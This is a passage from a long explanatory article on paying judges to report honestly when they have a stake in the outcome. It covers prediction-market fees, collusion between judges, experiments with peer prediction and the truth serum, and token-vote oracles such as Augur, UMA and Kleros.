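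Let M be the sum of all the traders' worst-case losses. The fee then raises fM. Putting the largest possible holding into the bound on the judges' pay gives the condition for a market that funds its own judges:

fM ≥ 2B(1 + f) / (fδ).

A higher fee helps twice, since it brings in more money and also shrinks the holding that the payments have to outweigh. For small fees the answer is close to the square root of 2B/(Mδ), so halving the fee requires judges' budgets four times smaller relative to the market. Solving the condition exactly gives these minimum fees:

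| Largest judge's budget as a share of M | δ = 1 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 17% | 29% |

Freeman and colleagues take 2–5% as the typical range for a trading fee. For a perfectly clear question and a budget share of 0.1%, they read a fee of "approximately 4%" off their plot, but the exact figure is 4.6%.

Suppose traders risk $1 million in total and no judge risks more than $1,000. A 4.6% fee raises about $45,700. The lowest possible price is 4.4 cents, so a judge could hold up to about 22,900 shares. With ten judges, k is about $4,570. When δ is 1, c is 0.5, and each honest judge receives half of k, or nearly $2,300, for looking up something everybody can see.

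Half the fee revenue would then be left over, because the bound of k per judge is too high here as well. If the organiser budgets for what judges can actually collect, the fee for a perfectly clear question falls from 4.6% to 3.2%. The saving is smaller for unclear questions, and at δ = 0.3 the fee falls only from 8.5% to 7.8%.

All these figures assume the worst case, in which a judge buys every share at the lowest price the fee allows, which she could do by coming back each time the price drops. If everyone trades only once, a large purchase drives up its own price, and the required fee is much lower. With a common type of market maker, $1 million at risk and a perfectly clear question, a fee under 5% is enough even when one judge spends $20,000, or 2% of the total, and gets about 23,000 shares. If she could keep returning to buy at the lowest price, the same money would buy over 450,000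 shares at that fee, and the market would need a fee of about 22% to fund itself.

Freeman and colleagues conclude that a 5% fee should be enough in practice, because even for δ = 0.3 a fee of roughly 5% covers the payment to a judge with 0.5% of the money, provided everyone trades once. But in their model nobody can tell whether several trades come from the same person, so an organiser could not enforce a one-trade rule. The figures in the table are the safer guide, and they support a 5% fee only for clear questions in markets where every judge is a very small trader.

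### Assumptions that may fail

The required payment depends mostly on the budget B, which the organiser of an anonymous market cannot check. Freeman and colleagues concede that a judge who was confident of swinging a verdict might raise a great deal of money, especially relative to a small market. They propose choosing the judges only after trading has closed. If the organiser draws ten judges from a pool of 500, each has a 2% chance of selection, and buying 1,000 extra shares in the hope of being selected and lying is worth only $2 on average.

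This works well against someone who plans an attack, but less well against a judge who bought 10,000 shares because she believed in them and later ended up on the panel. She now has a $1,000 incentive to lie and a $100 incentive to be honest. The budget is also based only on shares in this market, so a judge who has placed the same bet on another exchange has a larger stake than the formula allows for.

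The organiser also has to estimate μ₀ and μ₁ before paying anyone. Suppose he sets k at 250 because he thinks δ is 0.8, but it is really 0.4. Honesty then earns the shareholder only $50 more than lying, so she lies and takes the $100. Misplacing the midpoint causes a similar problem, because it widens the margin after one answer and narrows it after the other. Where judges' beliefs differ, Freeman and colleagues suggest using the lowest μ₁ and the highest μ₀ among them. This is safe but costs more, and the organiser still has to guess those values.

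He starts from the closing price, which traders can manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi, cited in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023), found that manipulated prices in prediction markets could persist for 60 days, especially when there were few traders.

Everything so far also assumes that the other judges are honest and that each judge acts alone. Two judges who each hold 1,000 shares can break the scheme by both falsely saying "yes". This raises the payout by $0.20 on their combined 2,000 shares, so they gain $400 and lose roughly $200 in judging pay. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative equilibria also remain and can pay more than honesty. They suggest scoring judges across several questions or tracking their reputations, but leave both to future work and do not analyse coalitions of judges.

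Shares in most prediction markets pay $1 or nothing, so a decisive false vote can earn the shareholder $1,000. To outweigh that, the organiser would need a k of 2,500 instead of 250, which would raise the bound on the bill to $25,000. More judges would make this worse, because k would no longer fall as m rises. Keeping the votes secret until everybody has answered helps, because a judge then can't be sure that her vote is decisive.

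Freeman and colleagues see fractional payouts as useful in their own right, because even a badly worded question gets a definite result. A trader who wants to insure herself against an event may disagree, because if it happens and three of the ten judges get it wrong, she recovers only 70% of what she was counting on.

### Traders who expect to vote

The fee calculation assumes that people trade honestly and might lie only when giving the verdict. Chakraborty and Das (2016), in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, studied what happens when traders know they will also decide the outcome. In their model, two people, Alice and Bob, each receive a private signal. The market opens at $0.50. Alice trades first, then Bob trades if he turns up, and then both vote. A share pays the average of the two votes, so it is worth $0, $0.50 or $1. Bob votes honestly if he has not traded. The model includes no fee and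 no payment for honesty.

Once Alice has traded, Bob knows how she will vote. If she pushed the price down, she profits from a low outcome and will vote "no" whatever she has seen. Bob can then join her or oppose her, and she can choose her trade so that he does better by joining.

The result depends on dividing the profit precisely. Suppose the market maker uses the common logarithmic pricing rule with its liquidity setting at 1,000, which fixes how slowly the price responds to trades. If Alice pushes the price to $0.10, Bob makes only $105 by selling further and voting "no" with her. He makes $511 by buying the price back up to $0.50 and voting "yes", and Alice loses the same amount. If she stops at $0.20, either choice earns him $223. So she stops there, he pushes the price to zero, both vote "no", and she makes $470. They split the profit about 68% to 32%, whoever funded the market maker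 pays all of it, and neither vote depends on the truth.

This collusion can break down if Bob is very likely to stay out of the market, because he votes honestly when he doesn't trade and Alice has to forecast his vote. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, where Alice is 52% sure of Bob's signal, the collusion continues unless Bob is at least 83% likely not to trade. Where she is 82% sure, the threshold is 96%. Above the threshold, the price at which Alice trades matches her real expectation of the result and generally reveals her signal, though she may still vote against it.

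Choosing judges after the close is a better defence here than against ordinary large holdings, because Alice can promise Bob a vote through her trade only if both of them know they will be voting. The model also shows that a market with only a few participants, all of whom will vote, can produce a confident price that contains almost no information.

### When every judge wants the same verdict

Some judges in a prediction market gain from "yes" and others from "no", but customers whose refunds depend on their reports all gain from the same answer. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) studies a company that refunds its customers in proportion to the fraction who report bad service. Without any other payment, each customer does best by reporting bad service, whatever service they received.

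One scheme adds the Peer Truth Serum and multiplies every payment and penalty by a constant α. Honesty is an equilibrium if α exceeds the full refund divided by nδ, where n is the number of customers and δ is a measure of correlation closely related to the update strength.

Suppose 40 customers can each receive a refund of up to $10. The service is good 80% of the time, and a customer who gets good service thinks a peer is 90% likely to have had it too. A false complaint earns her $0.25. Reporting good service honestly earns her (0.9/0.8 − 0.1/0.2)α = 0.625α more than lying, so α has to be just over $0.40. The honesty payments then total at most about $16. With honest reports, the company also pays about $80 in refunds, compared with $400 if everyone complained.

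As in the prediction market, the total paid for honesty does not depend on the number of customers. Total refunds grow with every customer, so in a large enough group the honesty payments become a trivial part of the company's costs. Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings simulated this using real measurements by 339 users of 5,825 web services, and the company's savings came close to the ideal with about 40 reporters per service. The simulated customers followed assigned strategies, so the simulation tests the arithmetic and not how people behave.

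They object that the prediction-market scheme takes the judges' beliefs from a price set by supposedly honest traders and does nothing about other equilibria. Their own payment needs only an estimate of δ. The other equilibria are harder to remove. If all 40 customers complain, each gets the full $10, and the researchers prove that no scheme can make honesty pay more than that without costing the company more than the full refund.

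The agreement to complain can fail if customers believe that some of them will be honest anyway. If one in ten is honest and the rest complain, only 8% of reports are of good service, so a match on one pays 11.5α. A customer who had good service may then prefer to report it, in the hope of being matched with an honest peer. But her margin for honesty falls from 0.625α to about 0.14α, so α has to be 4.6 times as large, and the payments could total around $74. In their work on Infochain, Goel and colleagues propose a simpler deterrent, which is to threaten an independent inspection, with heavy penalties, whenever complaints pass some threshold. That requires a trusted inspector, though perhaps only rarely.

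*Infochain* also estimates that honesty costs very little. In its example, only customers who complain get a refund, the service is good 95% of the time, and one customer's experience shifts her forecast of another's by one percentage point. With 25 customers, the honesty payments average 0.7% of the refund.

The average is low because gains and losses nearly cancel. In this example α is about 37% of the refund. A customer who truthfully reports bad service has a 94% chance of losing α and a 6% chance of winning about seven times the refund. She has to put up a deposit before she reports and be willing to take that gamble.

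The prediction-market payments, by contrast, are never negative, which is largely why they need such large fees. An organiser could subtract the same amount from every judge's pay without changing anybody's best answer. In the ten-judge market with c = 0.5, subtracting $112.50 from each payment would leave an honest judge gaining $12.50 nine times in ten, losing $112.50 the tenth time, and breaking even on average. Traders' fees would then have to cover little more than the judges' time, but honest judges would have to risk their own money on whether a stranger agrees with them.

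### Reports that can be shaded a little

A large enough payment can remove a judge's temptation to lie if she can only say "yes" or "no", but not if she reports a probability, because then she can exaggerate slightly. Suppose the investor's analyst, whose scoring-rule payments are in dollars, also gains $0.10 for every percentage point she adds to her probability, because the investor puts in more money. Her best exaggeration is five points, which gains her $0.50 and costs her $0.25 in expected score. If the investor doubles her scoring-rule payments, her best exaggeration falls to 2.5 points. Raising them further never brings it to zero, because a small enough exaggeration always gains her more than it costs.

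Wüthrich and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example is a city that asks experts about the risk of a hurricane in the next five years, invests in flood barriers according to the answers, and pays the experts once it knows whether a hurricane came. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that the barriers would devalue. If the decision responds to the experts' beliefs at all, no finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced. The unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' total stake divided by the budget. The distortion shrinks if the city's spending responds less to the forecasts, but that defeats some of the purpose of asking. The problem is easier to solve when the stake comes from a rational briber, because a finite budget can make bribes unprofitable.

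Wüthrich and colleagues also find that, for a decision based on the average forecast, the distortion falls as the number of experts rises. Extra judges don't reduce the bill in a prediction market, however, because that calculation gives every new judge a full budget of her own. Wüthrich and colleagues instead cap the combined stake of all the experts, so each new expert dilutes it. New judges help if they are disinterested, but the organiser of an anonymous market can't tell whether they are.

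### Tampering with the evidence

Someone with a stake may be able to influence honest judges by manipulating what they see. This matters for networks of independently owned sensors, whose readings trigger payments over a blockchain. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) models a *source*, such as a device's owner, who can manipulate the signals observers receive. The paper proves that a mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium only if no two true states could produce the same pattern of signals after manipulation.

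For location, this means the observers have to surround every place where the device might be. Each observer estimates its distance to the device from how quickly the device responds. The owner can delay the response to make the device seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Suppose two observers are ten kilometres apart on a road, with the device between them, four kilometres from the first and six from the second. The owner cannot make the device appear to be at the halfway point, because it would have to seem closer to the second observer than it is. But if the device is two kilometres beyond the second observer, the owner can make it appear to be five kilometres beyond, because that increases its apparent distance from both observers.

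Internet bandwidth is harder to handle because an owner can always slow her connection down. The mechanism can deter her from overstating her bandwidth, but not from understating it.

Milionis and colleagues also argue that if there is any chance that an observer is unconditionally honest, honesty is the only equilibrium. This does not seem to follow, because their payments include a bonus that observers get only if all of them name the same value. If the source and all the other observers have settled on a false location, an observer who names the true one loses the bonus, and a small chance that somebody else is honest does not make up for the loss. They do prove that the observers outside any coalition with the source must be able to identify the truth by themselves. An owner who secretly runs most of the observers can therefore defeat the scheme, so the network has to control who joins.

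*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to numerical measurements, using carbon credits for farmland as its example. Buyers pay landowners for carbon stored in the soil, and computer models estimate the carbon from the light the soil reflects. Seven of the eight models the researchers trained give higher readings for drier soil, so an owner can dry a field before the measurement and be paid for carbon that isn't there.

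The organiser can detect this only if the models react to dryness by different amounts. Suppose the soil holds 20 grams of carbon per kilogram, and drying raises one model's reading by 4 grams, to 24, and another's by 0.8, to 20.8. If the organiser knows that the first model is five times as sensitive to dryness, he can work back to 20. If drying instead raises both readings to 24, the models share an error, as in the example of the mistaken newspaper, except that here someone with a stake caused it. The readings are then the same as those from a field that really holds 24 grams, so any payment rule based on them that penalises the dried field also penalises the field with more carbon.

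Song and colleagues tested the correction on 37,280 European soil samples with simulated changes in moisture. Under the strongest manipulation, the usual ways of combining the models overstated the carbon by 31% to 57%, while the corrected estimate was off by about 1% on average. But the corrected estimate's typical error for an individual field was 57% even when nobody cheated, compared with 24% for a standard weighted average. The correction therefore works better for protecting a buyer of many parcels, where the errors average out, than for measuring a single field.

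A buyer who prefers the more accurate average could instead demand a deposit and keep it when the pattern of readings looks suspicious. For a typical one-hectare parcel, exaggerating the carbon by 20% earns the owner an extra $483. The test flags this exaggeration 7.7% of the time, but it also flags honest owners 5% of the time, so cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit by only about 2.7 percentage points. To deter it, the deposit would have to be $17,785, about four times what an honest owner earns from the parcel in a round.

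## Do people answer honestly under these payments?

All these calculations assume that judges can tell which answer earns them more and will give it. Most also assume that judges expect one another to be honest. Experiments on whether real people behave this way have had mixed results.

### A game in which lying together pays more

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran a game on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players imagined that they were children collecting sweets from one of two equally likely houses. Both houses gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20% of the sweets in one house and 70% in the other. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, who paid her according to her claim and the other players' claims. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. The players could not talk,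 but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

In the first version, the clown compared each of three players with one of the other two. A match on M&M's paid $1.50 and a match on gummy bears $1.20. Without a match, a player got $0.10 for claiming M&M's and $0.30 for claiming gummy bears. If the others were honest, a player holding M&M's could expect $0.92 from honesty and $0.67 from lying, so honesty was an equilibrium, and it paid $0.91 on average. But if all three players always claimed M&M's, they earned $1.50 each. The share of groups doing this rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end, while at most 5% of groups ended up honest.

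The researchers then tried to make lying together harder or less attractive. When both matches paid $1.50, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and players said afterwards that they had done this on purpose. In another version, four players earned only $0.15 each if they all made the same claim, while honesty paid $0.50 on average. Fewer than 2% of groups became unanimous, but no group settled on honesty.

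Two-thirds of the players who played alone for a flat $0.90 a round told the truth in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than scheming. Lehmann agrees, because the payments gave people a reason to coordinate on lies that most would not otherwise have told.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* objects that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, although a real organiser would. The flat-pay players differed in more than their pay, because they had no partners to coordinate with. They also had nothing to gain by lying, whereas the shareholder in the ten-judge market would still have the full $100 to gain if she were paid a flat fee.

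Peer prediction has done better in other studies. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform.

### Paying people to exaggerate

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested a situation closer to the shareholder's problem by paying some participants to lie. They showed people lists of names, brands and scientific terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was lying, careless or mistaken. Participants also predicted how many others would recognise each item, because these predictions are needed to calculate truth serum scores.

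In the first experiment, 133 people answered questions about 72 items. Some earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Some competed for $25 prizes, which went to the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores. In the second, with 117 students and 60 items, each claim of recognition earned 25 cents, and the truth serum paid or charged participants after every item. These are the shares of items that each group claimed to recognise:

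| | No special incentive | Paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Truth serum and paid to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

The truth serum cancelled nearly all of the exaggeration, but Weaver and Prelec had made sure that honesty would pay better. In the first experiment, claiming every item would have earned a typical participant an extra $4.17, while the chance of a prize was worth $8.33 on average. In the second, claiming every item would have earned about 8 cents an item, while participants actually earned 35 cents. So the experiments support the idea that a large enough payment can outweigh a stake, at least when the stake is a few dollars.

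Participants who were paid only to exaggerate also limited their lying, giving up $2.89 on average by not claiming every item. They still lied enough that truth-serum scoring would have favoured lying. When Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores for this group, claiming an invented item scored 0.23 on average and denying one scored 0.08. They suggest that participants underestimated how much the others were exaggerating, which would have made false claims "surprisingly common". The truth serum works well when the other respondents are honest, but may reward the wrong answer once enough of them are lying.

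The scores helped to identify bad respondents. In the second experiment's truth-serum group, people with higher total scores claimed to know fewer invented items (a correlation of −0.60). One of the three lowest scorers claimed to know a film that never reached American cinemas, but said they did not know *The Big Lebowski*. Honest mistakes were harder to remove. More than half of the group claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it looks like "interjection".

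Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, this time paying everyone 15 cents for each item they claimed. People who had signed the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for people under the truth serum. An oath costs less, but here it seems to have done little to stop people lying for even a small payment.

### The payment or the promise

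The truth-serum groups had heard that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that *Science* had published it. They may have been more honest only because they believed this, in which case random payments might have worked just as well. Weaver and Prelec tested this by giving 27 new participants the payments after each item without explaining them or asking for honesty. Over the whole survey, they claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who had heard the explanation and 24% for people on flat pay. But they claimed fewer as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they claimed fewer than either of the other groups, although only the difference from the flat-pay group was statistically significant.

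This is the cleanest test of the payment itself, but it leaves out the hardest part of peer prediction, which is that participants' answers affect one another's pay. The researchers fixed the payments in advance, using answers from the earlier truth-serum group, which they had encouraged to be honest. The 27 participants were therefore paid according to something like an answer key. The Halloween players also learned from their payments, but those payments depended on one another's claims, and many groups learned to lie together.

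Lehmann has a similar complaint about a 2020 test of peer prediction for long-term forecasts. Its participants were effectively playing against people from a forecasting tournament who already had an incentive to be truthful.

A survey of American psychologists tested little more than the effect of promising to reward truthful answers. Prelec and two colleagues asked 5,964 psychologists which of ten questionable research practices they had ever used, and 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay individuals. Instead, they told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum, and gave them a link to the *Science* article. They told the other group only that there would be a donation.

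In the truth-serum group, 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, against 27% in the other group. For stopping data collection early after getting the desired result, the figures were 22.5% and 15.6%. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% against 0.6%, but so few people admitted it that the difference could be due to chance. The groups hardly differed on several other practices. The donations did depend on the scores, but respondents got no feedback on what raised their scores, so any effect must have come from what they believed about the scoring. The researchers could not check the admissions and assumed that more of them meant more honesty, which is reasonable for something embarrassing.

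*Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (Fiedler and Schwarz, 2015) criticised the survey's methods and, using a survey of German psychologists, estimated that the practices were far less common. It distinguished between whether scientists had ever done something and how often they did it. This distinction matters a great deal for estimating misconduct, but less for comparing the two groups, because both answered the same questions.

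Explaining the payments in full, so that people need not trust the organiser, can backfire. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a popular scoring rule by asking people to report a probability they already knew. When participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong. The rule was not a form of peer prediction, but Weaver and Prelec likewise warn that details may confuse people or encourage them to game the system. An organiser can withhold the details more easily in a survey than in a prediction market, where a judge with $100 to gain has a strong reason to work out the formula herself.

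### Judges who want a friend to win

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) reports a field test of judges with a stake in the outcome. The researchers put 1,345 owners of tiny businesses in Amravati, India, into groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank one another on income, assets and expected profits. They told some groups that the rankings were only for research, and others that the highest-ranked person would get extra tickets in a lottery for a $100 grant. They then compared the rankings with what each owner had reported in an earlier survey.

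When the rankings could affect the lottery, they were 30% to 34% less closely related to the survey answers. People tended to favour relatives and close friends.

Some participants also received payments based on a version of the truth serum designed for small groups. The researchers did not explain the formula, but they told participants that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. When people with a stake reported in private, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of their rankings of others. Averaged over private and public reporting, the payments made up for nearly all of the accuracy lost because of the stake, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. They did little to improve people's rankings of themselves, which suggests they may also do little to make the shareholder honest,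 since she would be lying for her own benefit rather than a neighbour's.

Participants also had less at stake than the full $100 grant. Each person started with 20 tickets, and coming top of a ranking added one. In a group of five with one grant, that raised a person's chance from 20% to 20.8%, which is worth about $0.80. Participants did not know how many extra tickets were on offer, so they may have thought more was at stake. They also answered behind screens, which kept them from coordinating their answers.

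In an earlier experiment, Roth and Rigol (2016, *Paying for the Truth*) told Indian farmers that their reports about neighbours would decide who received cash prizes. Without payments for accuracy, the farmers lied to help family and friends. Peer prediction improved the reports about as much as paying farmers according to later checks. This is encouraging for questions that nobody can check, although here too the judges were mostly helping other people rather than themselves.

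These are the most relevant results for judges with a stake, but the experimental conditions were very different from those of a prediction market. None of the experiments described here let judges with a large personal stake talk beforehand, study the formula and return repeatedly to answer more questions. The Halloween game allowed repeated play, and many groups stopped answering honestly even though they had no outside stake.

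### Checking some of the answers instead

An organiser who can check even a few answers may do better without peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of paying students who grade essays. In both, a teaching assistant checks a random fraction of the grades, and the students' pay for those depends on agreement with the assistant. For the unchecked grades, one scheme pays a flat amount and the other uses peer prediction.

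The two students get 80% of their pass-or-fail grades right if they read carefully. Suppose that reading an essay takes each of them effort worth 0.06 points, that the assistant is always right, and that an essay's length is unrelated to its quality. If the assistant's grades replace the peer's in the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, a careful reader earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked essay, while a student who grades by length earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

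With flat pay for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile if 0.3p is at least 0.06, so checking 20% of the essays is enough. With peer prediction, students who all read earn 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.06, while students who all judge by length earn 0.5(1 − p), so reading pays better only if the assistant checks at least 61%. Peer prediction requires more checks because they must outweigh what the whole group can earn by judging by length, as well as make reading worth each student's effort.

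Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that none of the peer prediction schemes they examined reduces the checking needed for this goal. These included every scheme they knew of that needs no prior knowledge of the judges' signals and works for any group of three or more, but not Prelec's original truth serum, which needs a very large group. They assume that the judges can all observe some cue without effort and that the organiser does not mind how much he pays out, as with grades or points. They also report that a grading system based on spot checks and flat pay worked well over three years in a large class. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes tried peer prediction on three million student assessments from edX, an online course platform, but only in simulation, which cannot show how students would react to the payments.

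The comparison depends on what the organiser wants. Peer prediction needs the 61% checking rate to make honesty pay better than every other equilibrium. If he is content for honesty to be one equilibrium among several, peer prediction needs no checks. A student whose peer reads carefully earns 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12 by reading and nothing by judging by length. Flat pay without checks gives her no reason to read.

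Spot checks can also deter a judge with a stake. Suppose the organiser of the ten-judge market could establish the truth in one market out of ten, and that anyone who looks into the matter finds the right answer. To outweigh the shareholder's $100, the organiser would have to pay each judge $1,000 for a correct answer whenever he checked, or $100 per judge on average. Peer prediction would cost the same on a question this clear. But with spot checks the shareholder would lose by lying whatever the other nine judges did, and two shareholders could no longer protect each other's pay by lying together. For the bet on the Iranian nuclear site, the organiser would have nothing to check the answers against, but he could still pay the judges by peer prediction if enough of them expected the others to be honest.

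## How do token votes make a false verdict costly?

Spot checks need someone the organiser trusts to know the answer. Many blockchain prediction markets try to do without such a person. A program holds the traders' money and pays the winners automatically, but it has no direct access to facts such as who won an election, so people have to supply them. Blockchain developers call a system that supplies such facts an *oracle*, and one common kind is a *token vote*. Holders of a digital token vote on what happened, and their votes are weighted by the number of tokens they hold or deposit. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side usually lose some or all of their deposit, a penalty called *slashing*.

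### Why voters might settle on the truth

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed an early design in *SchellingCoin* (2014). It relies on a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. In his example, two prisoners in separate rooms see the same eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Random choices would match one time in eight. But one of the numbers is 100000, which stands out from others such as 59049 and 132156, so most people pick it.

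SchellingCoin's voters report a fact such as the price of Ethereum's currency in dollars. Each voter submits a scrambled version of her figure, then reveals the figure after submissions close. The program sorts the figures and rewards everyone in the middle half. Buterin argued that the truth is the strongest Schelling point because people who can't talk to each other would find it very hard to coordinate on anything else.

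Token voting is output agreement on a large scale, so it pays voters for predicting the vote. Even a voter who is certain that the event happened can expect to earn more by voting "no" if she thinks a misleading headline has persuaded most of the others that it didn't.

Rahman and colleagues point out that voters may be afraid to tell the truth if they see large token holders back a wrong answer early. Hiding the votes until the end helps, but a large holder can still announce how he will vote. Buterin expected that somebody with 49% of the votes could break SchellingCoin this way. In theory, even somebody with 1% could do it by offering a tiny bonus to anyone who copied his false answer, since the lie would then pay slightly more than the truth. Buterin called this "obviously absurd" in practice, because people would struggle to coordinate on any answer but the obvious one.

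Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, were less optimistic, because Schelling points describe how people coordinate when they can't communicate freely, whereas token holders can talk on Reddit and write programs that enforce their deals.

### Augur's growing deposits

Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, is designed to hold token votes as rarely as possible. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019) set out the rules of its second version in *Augur*. A market's creator names a reporter, who has 24 hours to state the outcome, and the creator's deposit depends on that report. Holders of Augur's token can dispute the report, alone or together, by depositing tokens on a different outcome. If nobody does so in time, the report stands.

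The deposit needed to change the outcome is 2A − 3S, where A is the number of tokens on all outcomes so far and S is the number already on the new outcome. Suppose the first report puts 100 tokens on "yes". Changing the outcome to "no" takes 200 tokens. Changing it back takes 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300, and changing it to "no" again takes 600. If the two sides continue, each deposit is twice the last.

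After each dispute, the leading outcome has twice as many tokens as all the others combined. If the dispute over this market stops here, "no" wins with 800 tokens against 400 on "yes". Augur destroys 80 of the losing tokens and divides the other 320 among the winners, who make a return of 40%. Williams and Peterson explain that if no tokens were destroyed, a rich attacker could keep disputing his own claims, finish on the true outcome and recover everything he had put on the false one.

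When one of these deposits reaches 2.5% of all tokens, Augur *forks*. Token holders then have up to 60 days to exchange their tokens for a new version, with one version for each possible outcome. They can't reverse the exchange, and any tokens they don't exchange stay locked. The version that receives the most tokens determines the outcome of the disputed market, and all other unsettled markets are on hold in the meantime. Even if the first deposit is the smallest allowed, 0.35 tokens, a dispute can last at most 20 rounds before Augur forks.

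Traders, rather than other voters, are supposed to punish a false verdict. Peterson and colleagues argue that nobody will bet on a version of the platform where the judges lied, so its tokens will earn no fees and become worthless, even if that version won the vote. SchellingCoin would have rewarded the people who voted for the false verdict because they were in the majority.

The argument is weaker when reasonable people disagree about the answer. Peterson and colleagues recall a 2006 bet on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did, but the betting exchange ruled that the conditions had not been met because the US Department of Defense had not confirmed it, as the contract required. On Augur, some token holders might follow the contract's wording and others its obvious intention, so both versions of the token could keep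 some value.

### How Augur's fee follows the money at risk

Traders pay Augur's judges through a fee on withdrawals. Token holders share the fee in proportion to the tokens they commit, and in a week with nothing to judge they can still collect a share by checking in. The losers of a dispute pay the winners, except in a fork, when Augur creates new tokens to pay the 40% return, which dilutes everyone else's holdings.

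In the scheme that Freeman and colleagues proposed, the fee had to cover payments large enough to outweigh the gain from lying. Augur's fee instead supports the price of the tokens that a liar would lose. Peterson and colleagues assume that an attacker could steal all the money in Augur's unsettled markets, plus up to half as much again from bets elsewhere that rely on Augur's verdicts. They also assume about half the tokens will go to the true version in a fork, so the attacker must sacrifice the other half. The attack is therefore unprofitable if all the tokens together are worth more than three times the money in Augur's markets, because half their value then exceeds the most that the attacker could steal.

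Augur aims for five times, to leave a margin. Its first version aimed for at least 7.5 times because the original *Augur* paper (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018) counted on only 20% of tokens reaching the true version. Augur's first version offered holders 5% extra in new tokens for moving within 60 days. The second instead locks the tokens of anyone who fails to move.

The fee starts at 1%, and each week Augur multiplies it by the target value of the tokens divided by their actual value. If markets hold $10 million, the target is $50 million. If the tokens are worth only $40 million, the fee rises from 1% to 1.25%. The higher fee should make the tokens more attractive to own and discourage some betting, both of which narrow the gap. The fee can't go above 33.3% or below 0.01%.

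A weekly adjustment may come too late when a big sporting event brings in a lot of money at once, though the margin between three and five times covers a sudden rise of about two-thirds. A harder problem is that Augur can't measure the bets made elsewhere, which add to an attacker's possible gain. These bets pay no fee to the judges, so they may also draw traders away from Augur and lower the value of its token.

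### UMA and Kleros

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of UMA, a separate system that Polymarket relies on to decide outcomes. Somebody proposes an outcome and typically deposits $750. The proposal stands unless a challenger deposits the same amount, which sends the question to a vote by holders of UMA's token. They submit hidden votes over a fixed period and then reveal them, and an outcome needs 65% to win.

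The party that turns out to be wrong forfeits its deposit. UMA pays voters in newly created tokens, which puts much of the cost on holders who don't vote. It also takes tokens from voters who miss a vote.

Most challenges are fairly routine. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes up to June 2026 and found that 54% ended in a ruling that somebody had proposed an outcome too early. Such a proposal may be an honest mistake, and the same answer may later prove correct. Holding votes only on challenged proposals saves a great deal of voting, but a false proposal stands if nobody challenges it.

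Kleros, which settles contract disputes as well as questions of fact, has a small panel vote instead of every token holder. People deposit its token to become eligible as jurors, and the system draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. The parties to the dispute pay the jurors' fees. Jurors who vote against the final result lose tokens to those who voted for it. The losing party can appeal to a larger panel, which costs more because there are more jurors to pay.

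Suppose an attacker owns 30% of the deposited tokens, and appeals enlarge the panel from 3 jurors to 7 and then to 15. His chance of controlling a majority falls from 22% to 13% and then to 5%. For an attacker with 60% of the tokens, the same appeals raise the chance from 65% to 71% and then to 79%. Appeals therefore protect against an attacker who got lucky in the first draw, but they help one who owns most of the tokens. Rahman and colleagues favour larger panels on appeal because these panels make an attack more expensive only when people keep disputing the result.

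### How large the deposits must be

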